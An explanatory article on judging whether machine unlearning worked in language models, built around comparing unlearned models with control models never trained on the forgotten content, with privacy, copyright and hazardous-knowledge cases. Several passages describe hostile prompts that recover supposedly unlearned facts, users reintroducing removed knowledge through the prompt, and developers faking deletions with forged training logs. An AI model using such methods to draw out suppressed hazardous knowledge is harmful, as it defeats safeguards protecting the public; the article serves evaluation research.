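# Judging whether a language model has forgotten: comparison with models that never saw the content

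## What forgetting means and what it is compared with

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses part of what it learned, without retraining it from scratch. Developers of large language models use it when someone wants a book, a person's records or dangerous knowledge removed from a model. Checking afterwards whether the procedure worked is harder than it looks.

Suppose a developer has tried to make a language model forget a novel by unlearning. Under plain questioning, the model gets almost nothing about the plot right. A tester then tries an attack, which is rewording or pressure meant to get around the unlearning, and the model answers 40% of the questions correctly. Nobody can tell whether that is a lot without giving the same test, under the same attack, to a model that never saw the novel. That model might also score 40% if the plot is conventional, or it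 might score 3%.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this case. They trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on all of TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They then applied four unlearning methods to remove two of the authors, and had another language model write and rewrite eight kinds of hostile prompts. Depending on the method, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 87.5% against the model before unlearning. The unlearning may have almost completely failed, but the table of attack results doesn't establish this, because it compares the unlearned models only with the original and not with a model that had never been trained on the two authors. One of the "recovered" answers is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which his surname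 strongly suggests. The scoring was also lenient, counting an attack as successful if a judging model rated the response above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a person checked ten responses by hand, two that the judge had counted as leaks were plausible but wrong. A model that had never seen either author would presumably produce some plausible wrong answers as well, but we don't know how many.

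### What training on a text does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a longer passage is the product of these single steps, which Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write in essentially this form, with p for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens that follow it:

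P(y₁…yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If each of 50 tokens has probability 0.9, the passage has a probability of about 0.005; at 0.99 per token, it is about 0.6. To reproduce a long passage word for word, a model must therefore give nearly every token a probability near 1, whereas it can get a short phrase right because the phrase is the obvious thing to write. The software turns probabilities into text either by drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities or by always taking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

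Training on a text adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that each token in the text becomes slightly more likely where it appears. The same adjustment changes the probabilities of other texts, such as those with the same facts or a similar style. What the model learned from one book is therefore not stored separately, where an engineer could delete it. The model may also have learned much of the book's content from reviews and encyclopaedia entries.

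People ask for deletion on grounds of privacy, copyright and safety. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws in Britain and California, which let individuals request the erasure of their personal data. Recent lawsuits have made copyright a pressing concern. For safety, a developer may not want a public model to explain how to make a chemical or biological weapon. These grounds require different degrees of forgetting. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, consider it enough for a model to stop reproducing copyrighted text under standard conditions, but hold that hazardous knowledge must be fully removed because a determined attacker will look for whatever remains.

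### Terms

The *forget set* is the text or facts the model should lose. The *retain set* is the rest of the training data, which it should keep. The *base model* was trained on both, and an unlearning procedure turns it into the *unlearned model*. A *control model* is a comparable model that was never trained on the forget set. Papers also call it the retrained, retain, reference or oracle model.

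*Exact unlearning* means training again from scratch on the retain set alone. This produces a control model by construction, but is usually too expensive for large models. *Approximate unlearning* starts from the base model and tries to reach a similar result at lower cost. The unlearning benchmark *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "approximate" for any efficient procedure that stands in for retraining. Feng and colleagues use it only for methods that aim to remove the data's influence in a statistical sense, and call methods that train a model to refuse or withhold "heuristic". The wider sense is more convenient because a tester examining a finished model often cannot tell whether the data's influence was removed or the model was trained to withhold it.

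Most researchers in this field define forgetting by comparison with a model that never saw the content, whereas in ordinary speech forgetting something means being unable to produce it. Shankar and colleagues distinguish suppressed behaviour and weakened internal representations from true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. None of the families of methods they review achieves it. For Lee and colleagues, the ideal is that any measurement, on any body of text, gives about the same result for the unlearned model as for the retrained one. By this standard, a procedure also fails if the unlearned model scores lower on the forget set than a model that never saw it, which is called *over-forgetting*. Researchers dispute whether retraining is the right target for every kind of request.

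Writers often blur three more words for what a model does with a particular text. *Completion* means that the model, given the beginning of a text, produces the rest, whether or not it trained on that text. *Memorization* means that the weights store information about a specific training text. *Extraction* is a completion that someone can show to come from memorized training text. Researchers disagree about how much evidence this requires. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, count a completed text as extracted once the tester has proved that it was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues consider this too weak, because a model could complete a predictable sentence from its training data without having memorized it. They also require the model to give the text a higher probability than it gives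 comparable text it never saw. Their rule is better for judging unlearning, because testers already know that the forget set was in the training data, and under the looser rule every completion of it would count as extraction.

### Where a correct answer can come from

A correct answer about the forget set may come from information still in the weights. That is what the tester is looking for.

A correct answer may also come from a guess or an inference. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, and a model with broad general knowledge will do better than chance on most subjects. For example, a model could infer Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace from the name.

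The test may also have supplied the answer, which is called *information injection*. In a deliberately silly example, Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with a public training corpus, to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it. It reproduced both groups at the same rate because the words were in the prompt. If they had tested only the training passages, the model could have seemed to be recalling a large amount of memorized text. Real tests can leak answers less visibly. Feng and colleagues show that a computer-optimized prompt may carry information about the answers, and that further training, even on supposedly unrelated questions, may teach the model something about the forget set.

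The unlearned model's score lumps all of this together, and a little algebra shows why nobody can pull it apart afterwards. Let r be the share of questions whose answers are still in the weights and available to the test. Let g be the chance of getting any other question right by guesswork, inference or help from the test. The expected score is then

U = r + (1 − r)g

A U of 40% is consistent with r = 40% and g = 0, with r = 20% and g = 25%, or with r = 0 and g = 40%. In the last case, the model has forgotten everything that the test could reach. Because there is one equation with two unknowns, asking ten times as many questions would measure U more precisely but would not separate r from g. A stronger attack may not help either, since a higher score could mean that the attack reached more of what was left or that it gave away more of the answers.

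### Three models and one test

The way out is to measure g separately, on a model for which r is zero. The tester gives an identical test to the base model, the unlearned model and the control model and records the scores B, U and C. Identical has to cover the questions and their wording, the decoding, the scoring rule and, where there is an attack, the effort that goes into it. The *excess over control* is

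U − C

In the example of the novel, the base model might score 90%. If the control scores 35% under the attack, the excess is 5 percentage points, and most of the 40% did not come from memory of the novel. If the control scores 5%, the excess is 35 points. Evaluators cannot assume that the control would score zero, because in experiments by Liu and colleagues, models retrained without certain passages still completed about two in five of them word for word.

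An excess of 5 points means more on a test where the base model beats the control by 10 points than on one where it beats it by 60. Dividing by that gap gives the *normalised excess*:

(U − C) / (B − C)

The ratio (U − C)/(B − C) is 0 when the unlearned model scores like the control and 1 when it scores like the base model. For the novel, it is 0.09 with the higher control score and 0.41 with the lower. In the simple model above, if s is the share of questions that the base model can answer from its weights, and g is the same for all three models, then U − C = r(1 − g) and B − C = s(1 − g). The ratio is therefore r/s, the fraction of the original knowledge that the test can still detect.

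That result depends on the assumption about g, which unlearning can break by damaging the model in general. Suppose the control scores 30%. An unlearned model that still knows the answers to 20% of the questions, but is so damaged that it guesses only 12.5% of the rest correctly, also scores 30%, so its excess is zero.

Lee and colleagues publish all three scores, so the formulas can be tried on real models. They started from a model whose training data did not include the Harry Potter novels. They trained one copy on the novels and a fan encyclopaedia (the base model) and another on the encyclopaedia only (the control). They asked questions about the novels and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the reference answers. The base model scored 59.4 and the control 28.9. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

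| Unlearning method | U | U − C | (U − C)/(B − C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | 55.7 | 26.8 | 0.88 |
| Task vectors | 52.4 | 23.5 | 0.77 |
| Negative preference optimization, with a penalty for drifting on the retain set | 25.0 | −3.9 | −0.13 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | −28.9 | −0.95 |

The first two methods train a copy of the model further on the novels and subtract the resulting change, one from the output probabilities and the other from the weights. By this test, they removed rather little. Negative preference optimization pushes down the probability of the forget set and ended slightly below the control. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, has the lowest U, but it also scored zero on questions about the retain set, so it had wrecked the model.

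The normalised excess is not a published standard for language models, but *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (Balordi, Stella and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related score for image classifiers, (B − U)/(B − C), which equals one minus the normalised excess. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports the excess with its sign reversed, C − U, and Lee and colleagues divide the excess by C. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) defines a classifier's "residual knowledge" through a ratio that exceeds 1 when the unlearned model is more likely than the retrained one to recognise slightly altered forget-set examples. Cooper and colleagues also subtract a baseline, but they get it by testing the same model on unseen texts, whereas the baseline C comes from testing a model that never saw the content on the same text.

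Some authors leave the control out of the formula. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) measures forgetting as the fractional drop from the original model's score. For the novel, the score falls from 90 to 40, so the measured drop is 56% whether a model never trained on the book would have scored 35 or 5.

Normalising fails when B is close to C. Suppose that on 100 questions the base model gets 42 right and the control 40. An unlearned model that gets 41 right has a normalised excess of 0.5. Two more lucky answers would raise it to 1.5, and three fewer correct answers would instead lower it to −1, though nothing of interest has changed. Balordi and colleagues study models that several parties train jointly, and they see the gap narrow as the parties' data become more alike and removing one party's share makes less difference. When the gap is this small, a tester should report the three raw scores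 without the ratio. It is better still to look for other questions, because a test on which the base model barely beats a model that never saw the text cannot detect forgetting.

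## What a model that never saw a text can still produce

A control model rarely scores zero, because a model trained on a language can predict much of any text in it. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained small models on news and on Wikipedia and tested them on articles held back from training. Given the true text up to each point, the models predicted the next token correctly 31% of the time for news and 50% for Wikipedia.

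Predictability varies widely around these averages. In a legal formula, a table or a web page built from a template, nearly every token may have a probability close to 1, so a model can reproduce even a long passage exactly without having seen it.

### Retraining without the completed passages

Liu and colleagues built control models and measured what they could still complete. They first pretrained models in four sizes, from about 300 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They then prompted the model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the 50-token passages for which greedy decoding produced the next 25 tokens exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages. They used these passages as the forget set for exact unlearning, deleting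 them from the training data and training a new model of the same size from scratch on the rest.

In the mildest version, they deleted only exact 50-token copies. In the stricter versions, they slid a 50-token window along the corpus and deleted its contents wherever it shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with any of the passages. These are the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

| What they deleted | Share of the corpus left | Passages still completed |
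|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Windows sharing a run of 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Windows sharing a run of 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Windows sharing a run of 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

At the other sizes, the new models completed between 40% and 48% of the passages after exact deletion and between 1.0% and 1.8% after the strictest deletion.

The 40% rate applies only to passages that the base model completed, which is why the base model itself scores 100% on this test. The passages also come from the openings of web pages, which often contain titles, menus and standard notices. Without this selection, the rate is far lower. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) compared emails from the Enron collection, which the open model Pythia 2.8B was trained on, with 10,000 emails from another collection that it was not trained on. Even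 with a very large number of attempts per email, the model generated fewer than 1% of the unseen emails word for word, against more than 5% of the training emails. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two collections.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that as a deduplicated training set grew, the share of training passages that the model could complete fell until it almost exactly matched the share for unseen passages. For such a model, B and C are almost equal on a completion test, and completing a training passage is no evidence that the model memorized it.

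### Were the surviving passages really gone?

Liu and colleagues print a random sample of the texts that a model could still produce after exact deletion, and most are templates. One is a genealogy page that invites the reader to join a community for the surname Newland, and another is a study-guide citation for *The Pearl*. The corpus held other pages with the same wording but different names, and the prompt supplied the right name. The clause of the United States Constitution that makes federal law supreme survived the 20-token filter. The texts that survived the 5-token filter were mostly predictable sequences, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and counting in Roman numerals. An exception is a numbered list of the first four American presidents with their dates in office, which a model could put together from facts on many other pages.

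The study found no creative generalization among the survivors, meaning no completion that neither neighbouring text nor a recognizable pattern could explain. Its largest model was small by current standards, and a more capable one might produce such completions.

If near-copies stayed in the corpus, though, the new model may have seen these passages after all, and the 40% would show only that deleting exact copies is a poor way to delete a text. Much of the evidence supports this objection. Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for near-duplicates, meaning texts fewer than 20 token edits away from a survivor. They found some for every survivor they checked, though the search took so much computation that they show results for only six. One survivor quotes the Sixth Amendment, and a near-duplicate of it escapes an exact filter because it replaces "speedy and public" with dots and prints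 "wherein" as two words. The table gives stronger evidence. When they deleted a further 0.6% of the corpus because it shared 20-token runs with the passages, the completion rate fell from 40% to 8%, so about four fifths of the survivors seem to have depended on text that most people would call a copy.

The objection does not work for the remainder. The 151,598 passages contain about 7.6 million tokens, or 0.02% of the corpus. The 5-token rule deleted 31% of the corpus, more than ten billion tokens, and the new model still completed 1% of the passages. Five tokens are often an ordinary phrase, so a definition that counts nearly a third of the corpus as copies of the forget set is too loose to be useful. The passages that were still completed after stricter filtering were also more likely to be ones that GPT-2 XL, which was trained on a different corpus, can complete.

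Even where the objection is right, a completion does not prove that the deleted page is still in the weights. If an unlearned model recites the Sixth Amendment, the words may come from the deleted page or from another page that quotes the amendment.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) cites the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini for the view that a model must have stored a piece of training text if it can produce a sufficiently long and unique stretch of it. The surviving passages are consistent with this view because they were not unique. Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model can store a text that appears in none of its training documents. They chose texts of about 250 tokens that were almost certainly too recent for the models to have seen, made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, and trained open models briefly on the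 copies. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word when about half the tokens in every copy had been replaced at random. Cutting the text into short overlapping fragments mostly did not work. In the successful cases the weights did store the text, as Carlini would expect, although no training document contained it. Scans and transcripts with scattered errors could have a similar effect, so a control trained on many such copies of a book may reproduce it even though a search of the training data for exact passages would not find it.

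### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang and colleagues define memorization in a way that leaves out whatever a model would have produced anyway. Let D be the full training set, S a random part of it, A the training procedure, and M(f, x) the score of model f on text x. The *counterfactual memorization* of x is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

where E is an average over many random choices of S and many training runs. In words, it is the average score of models trained with the text minus the average score of models trained without it. For a single text this is B − C, so it measures how much unlearning could remove.

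They estimated it with 400 models for each of three collections of about two million documents. Each model trained on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 did not. M was the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly. They needed many models because training runs differ by chance, and the ranking of texts by score only began to settle at around 100 models.

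A news item printed in capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a suspended Texas student 0.28, and a notice about stock options 0.04. The stock notice scored low because the same wording recurs with other company names, so models that weren't trained on the notice did nearly as well as those that were. A text can also score low because it is so garbled that even the models trained on it did not learn it.

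The following numbers are invented, and show how a famous quotation differs from a private address:

| Text left out of training | Average score with it | Average score without it | mem(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page quoting "To be, or not to be" | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| The only page giving a private address | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| One of 20 pages giving the same address | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

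Removing one page with the quotation barely changes the score, because many other pages contain the same line. The score drops a lot when the only page with the address is removed, but it is still 0.30, since a street name makes the word "Street" likely and a town suggests the start of a postcode. In the last row, the model scores high on the address, but the measure is close to zero because 19 other pages also contain it. To find out whether the model has memorized the address, a tester has to leave out all 20 pages together, which would lower the score to about 0.30.

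Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in real data. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents that had near-duplicates, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual memorization (a correlation of −0.39). This is because the researchers sampled documents at random, so a model trained without a document had often trained on a near-duplicate of it. If a document has ten near-duplicates and each model trains on a random quarter of the data, about 94% of the models trained without the document will have trained on at least one of the ten (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

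Training hundreds of large models for a test like this is impractical. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a substitute that needs only the model under test. The metric is the probability of a continuation after its own prompt, divided by its average probability after randomly chosen prompts. "John Doe" is a likely continuation of many sentences about crime, so its ratio is low even if one of those sentences was in the training data. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the passages that an ordinary completion test would label memorized failed this stricter test. About 40% of the passages in a set where each occurs only once in the training data also failed it. On 50 passages for which they also trained control models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with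 counterfactual memorization.

The ratio helps catch common phrases, but it does not replace a control. For example, H, I, J is likely after E, F, G and unlikely after a random prompt, so the ratio is high even though a model can continue the alphabet without having seen the page being tested.

### Facts that a model can infer or guess

A control model can answer questions about a book it was not trained on if its training data included other texts about the book, as Lee and colleagues' control did with the Harry Potter novels. Facts are harder to remove than wording because they appear in many forms and can be inferred from one another.

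In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) use an invented family as an example. The fact to be forgotten is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model can still state that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, anyone who gets those two answers can infer that Wyatt is her child. In a real family, the inference would be only probable, because Camila might be Wyatt's stepmother. They call a fact *deeply unlearned* when it can no longer be derived, using a given set of rules, from the facts the model retains.

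Researchers trained four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships, and tried four unlearning methods. The methods could remove a single target fact, but they either left enough other facts to derive it or erased more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

Exact unlearning would also fail this test. A model retrained without the one sentence about Camila and Wyatt would still learn about the husband and the father from the retain set. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but may still retain the facts about who each one's parents are. An unlearned model can therefore give the right answer in such a case even if the deleted sentence left no trace.

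Wu and colleagues check what the rules can derive from the model's answers, not whether the model makes the inference itself. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports an experiment in which a model did. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on distances and compass directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no training document identified the places. The trained model could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, with none of the distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

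To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers measured how often the model gave the same answers when asked about the other unnamed places. Over ten training runs, it consistently did better than this baseline, but it was not reliable. The training data also held about 5,000 measurements for each place, all pointing to the same answer, while a deleted fact will usually leave much less evidence in ordinary text. The experiment shows that a model can state a fact that no training document stated, but gives little idea of how often this happens.

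Guessing from a name is easier to measure. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether multilingual models could produce people's email addresses when given their names. The training corpus is public, so the researchers knew which addresses the models had trained on. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got 172 addresses right across 32 languages, or 0.06% of the attempts. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses in which the part before the @ sign was nearly identical to the person's name. Only three of the 172 were among the addresses the model could also complete from the original training text. The models could also reconstruct addresses they had never trained on when the prompt included enough of the address.

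Phone numbers cannot be inferred from names, and the models almost never produced a correct one when prompted with a name. In the few exceptions, the prompt also contained an email address that included the phone number's digits. When Luo and colleagues prompted with the original training text instead, many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only one or two digits. They conclude that earlier studies overestimated how much personal information language models memorize. Their own models produced so few correct answers that this conclusion may not hold for larger models, which memorize more. Testers can draw the narrower, well-supported conclusion that a correct email address is weak evidence of memory if the prompt contains the owner's name.

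### What "never saw" has to mean

A control that never saw the forget set can mean one whose training data lacks the exact string. This is easy to check but guarantees little, since the controls that Liu and colleagues built this way completed at least 40% of the passages.

Saying that a model never saw a text can also mean that it saw no near-duplicates, in which case someone has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as the same. In one experiment, the 20-token rule removed less than 1% of the corpus and stopped most of the completions, so it is a reasonable starting point for tests of wording. The 5-token rule removed so much of the corpus that the resulting model differs from the base model in far more than the forget set.

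It can also mean that the information is missing in any wording, along with anything from which a model could infer it. People who want a private fact or a dangerous method removed usually mean this, but nobody can say exactly how much it covers. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built an unlearning benchmark called BLUR, ask what a model that has unlearned bioweapons should say about Botox as a migraine treatment, since botulinum toxin is both a medicine and a possible weapon. In the Ross family example, a control that cannot infer who Wyatt's mother is must also be missing either his father's identity or her husband's, though nobody asked to remove either.

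The choice of control affects what an excess of zero means. Suppose a developer unlearns one page containing a private address and compares the result with a control trained without that page. Nineteen other pages with the address remain in both models' training data, so both recite it equally often and the excess over the control is zero. The comparison correctly shows that the one page no longer affects the model's output, but anyone who asks the model can still get the address.

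## Choosing what the unlearned model should match

A tester has to write down the claim about a model before choosing the comparison, because an excess of zero can support one claim and be irrelevant to another, as the address on 20 pages shows.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish two aims that people call unlearning. *Removal* means ending the influence of particular training data on the weights, and *suppression* means keeping particular content out of the outputs. Neither guarantees the other, since a model retrained without someone's phone number may still generate it from what it learned about other numbers. A model behind an output filter may also still have the number in its weights.

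In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) leave the original model's weights unchanged and attach small modules that damp selected neurons when a prompt touches the forget set. They report that a statistical test on TOFU could not distinguish the result from a retrained model, and they conclude that the knowledge is gone because the model scored low under hostile prompts on another benchmark. They may be right that the knowledge no longer appears in the model's outputs, but it has not been removed, because anyone who holds the files could detach the modules and recover the original model.

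### Privacy

Someone who asks a company to delete their data usually wants the model to be as it would have been without the data. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, give the usual formal version, in which the unlearned model must be indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. The definition compares probabilities, not two particular models, because training involves random choices and could have ended in many slightly different models. In a simple form, it requires that for every outcome E

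e^(−ε) × P_control(E) ≤ P_unlearned(E) ≤ e^ε × P_control(E)

E can be a particular answer or set of weights, and ε is a small number that sets the tolerance. With ε = 0.1, if the control gives an answer 30% of the time, the unlearned model must give it between about 27% and 33% of the time. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, measure the gap with a Rényi divergence instead, but they also compute it in both directions and take the larger value.

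The lower limit rules out over-forgetting. Suppose a control, given a woman's name and the first half of her email address, guesses the second half 30% of the time, because addresses tend to follow names. If an unlearned model never guesses it, but guesses as usual for other people with similar names, she stands out. Anyone who compares the model's guesses for her with its guesses for a hundred other names could infer that she had asked for deletion, which she may not want known. Shumailov and colleagues note that privacy mechanisms can themselves leak information, and cite earlier work by several of the same researchers that observed a similar effect in unlearning. The definition does not address how often an outsider could exploit such a dip in a large language model.

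Averages can hide both kinds of failure. If the unlearned model scores 30 points above the control on one person's data and 30 points below it on another's, the mean difference is zero even though the unlearning failed for both people. A privacy test should therefore report results for each person. It should also set in advance how large a difference is acceptable, because a statistical test that finds no difference, like the one Prenkaj and colleagues used, may have had too little data to detect one.

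Matching the control is enough only if the complaint is about the use of the data. Bogen and colleagues suggest that if a company trained on someone's records without consent, removing them might satisfy the request even if the model can still infer things about that person from other people's properly obtained data. Other complaints are about exposure. In one of their examples, a user supplies a person's address and demographic details, and a retrained model reveals something about that person's health by generalizing from similar people. A control would do the same, so the excess would be zero even though the person would still be exposed. In such a case, the target should be a low absolute score, regardless of the control's score.

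### Copyright

Copyright law allows two people to create the same work independently. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, quote the United States Supreme Court's example of two poets who, without knowing of each other, write identical poems. Neither has copied, so both poems are original. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Vyas and colleagues turn this test into a comparison with a "safe" model, one trained without access to the work.

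Let x be a prompt and y an output. A model is *k-near access-free* if, for every copyrighted work in a given collection, every prompt x and every output y,

log₂ [P_model(y | x) / P_safe(y | x)] ≤ k

where P_safe belongs to the safe model for that work. In words, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as it would be from a model that never had access to the work. Adding up the probabilities of all outputs that are substantially similar to the work gives a bound on copying:

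P_model(copy | x) ≤ 2^k × P_safe(copy | x)

For example, if k is 10, the model can be at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to produce a given passage. If the safe model has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing the passage by accident, the limit is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If the safe model already produces it 1% of the time, the limit is above 100%, so it gives no protection. Vyas and colleagues also allow a version that averages the logarithm over the model's outputs. This version gives a similar bound only if the logarithm is seldom far from its average.

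To test unlearning, the tester substitutes the unlearned model for the model in the definition, and the control for the safe model. The bound on copying sets only a maximum, so a model that never reproduces the work passes, no matter how often the control would reproduce it. Over-forgetting may make the model less useful, but it is not a copyright failure. The full definition is stricter than a copyright test needs, because a badly damaged model that writes gibberish would violate it. The control hardly ever writes the same gibberish, even though gibberish infringes no copyright. A tester concerned only with copying can therefore apply the second inequality alone.

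The two purposes also differ in how much leakage matters. Leaking a yes-or-no diagnosis can seriously breach privacy even though it is only one bit of information, while leaking a few bits of a novel is unlikely to infringe its copyright. Vyas and colleagues add that a model whose weights encoded its entire training set would completely violate *differential privacy*, a standard that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. But it could still meet their definition of copyright protection if it never generated anything similar to the protected works.

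If the user pastes the work into the prompt and asks for it back (information injection), the safe model will comply as readily as the tested one, so the definition rightly does not count this as copying by the model. But comparing one prompt at a time can miss copying that builds up over many prompts. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can be near access-free and still enable verbatim copying, because the definition guarantees nothing across many prompts, or for a single prompt built from a work's unprotected ideas. For example, if each of 50 prompts yields a passage that is only twice as likely as it would be from the safe model, the whole sequence can be 2⁵⁰ times as likely. Testers should therefore compare whole extraction sessions as well as single prompts.

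### Dangerous knowledge

For dangerous knowledge, the aim is to stop the model from helping with something, such as developing a biological weapon. Shumailov and colleagues define this separately from unlearning for privacy, because the developer starts from the unwanted ability and may not know which training documents produced it. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model could derive formulas for toxic molecules from an ordinary school chemistry curriculum, which nobody would want to delete.

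The control here is a model trained without the hazardous documents, for instance because its developers filtered them out before pretraining. It shows what removing the documents would achieve, which may not be enough to make a model safe to release. Suppose the control correctly answers 55% of the questions about making a toxin and the unlearned model answers 54%. The unlearning has worked about as well as removing the documents would have, but the model may still be too capable to release. The tester therefore needs to set a limit on the unlearned model's score in advance, independently of the control.

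The control still helps the developer decide what to do when the unlearned model exceeds the limit. If the unlearned model scores well above the control, a better unlearning method might solve the problem. If both models exceed the limit by the same amount, forgetting the same documents more thoroughly won't help. The developer would have to remove more material, filter requests and answers, or restrict who can use the model.

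Scoring below the control is desirable here if the model can still do its permitted work, with two exceptions. A model that reliably gets only 5% of four-option questions right, far below chance, is avoiding the correct answers, so it almost certainly still has information about them. Refusals can also reveal information. Shumailov and colleagues observe that a refusal to explain one chemical recipe may show a malicious user which recipes are worth pursuing.

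The limit is hard to set because the danger depends partly on the user. In another of Bogen and colleagues' examples, the user already has most of what they need to make a toxic molecule, and the model supplies one missing reaction that is harmless by itself. A multiple-choice test would probably not detect this kind of help, so a low score on one is not enough to show that the model can't provide it.

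### Objections to the retraining standard

Retraining a model without the forget set gives developers a target to aim for and testers a model to compare against. Critics have objected to retraining as a standard on several grounds, most of which weaken the case for using it as a target more than the case for using it in tests.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that inspecting a model's final weights can't prove that data was deleted, because different training data can produce the same weights. Training usually proceeds in small batches, and each step changes the weights by the average of the changes computed for the examples in the batch. Two examples that would change a weight by 1 and 3 therefore have the same effect as two that would each change it by 2. A dishonest developer can fake a deletion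 by taking the log of the original training run and replacing every batch that contains the deleted example with one that doesn't but produces nearly the same step. An auditor who recomputes each step will find the log valid, although the developer never changed the model. Thudi and colleagues prove that such substitutes exist under realistic assumptions and find them for standard models and datasets. They conclude that an auditor has to inspect the unlearning procedure itself.

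This argument defeats retraining as a goal if success means having weights that *could* have come from the retain set, since the original model might meet that condition without any unlearning. A tester can still compare behaviour. If the unlearned model recites a private address far more often than models trained in the ordinary way without it, a specially constructed series of batches that could have led to the same weights does not account for the difference. The source of the control matters, though, because a developer who can forge a log could also pass off a model trained on the forget set as a control. That would raise the control's score and make the excess look small. The tester should train the control, supervise its training, or get it from someone with no interest in the result.

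*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) raises the more practical objection that definitions based on a retrained model are "generally not auditable", and proposes a statistical test of independence instead. This is a good reason to look for substitutes when no control exists, but not a reason to avoid using a control that is available.

Bogen and colleagues question whether retraining is well defined. To retrain a model without Spiderman, someone has to decide whether to delete only the copyrighted pictures or also photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything to do with comics, spiders, red and blue would remove far too much, but a narrow deletion may leave the unwanted ability in place. For example, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, can still draw something resembling Mickey Mouse, because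 people had licensed personal photographs in which he appears.

Bogen and colleagues apply this to a defence that a company might offer in court. The company retrains its model without the plaintiff's work, shows that the new model produces a similar output, and concludes that it did not copy the work. They call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect", because the new model may have learned from other copies of the work or from derivative works. They are also wary of the opposite argument, that a different output from the retrained model proves copying, because two training runs on the same data can produce noticeably different outputs.

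These criticisms limit the control's usefulness for measurement. Its score means little unless testers state exactly what its training data left out, and they cannot tell from a single control how much of a difference is due to chance. They can address both problems by training several controls and using both a narrow and a broad deletion rule, though this takes more computation. If the conclusion changes with the rule, they should report that. Retraining is less useful as a goal than as a measure, because a retrained model may still output the unwanted content.

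Shumailov and colleagues argue that even perfect removal fails to control content, because a user can put the knowledge back. In their example, a developer removes the concept of a tiger. The model still has the concepts of "cat", "big" and "striped", which are needed for other animals, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and ask questions about it. They call this *ununlearning*. A user could do the same with a bomb if the model retains enough chemistry. They do not measure how often this works, which would depend on how well the model reasons and how much the user already knows.

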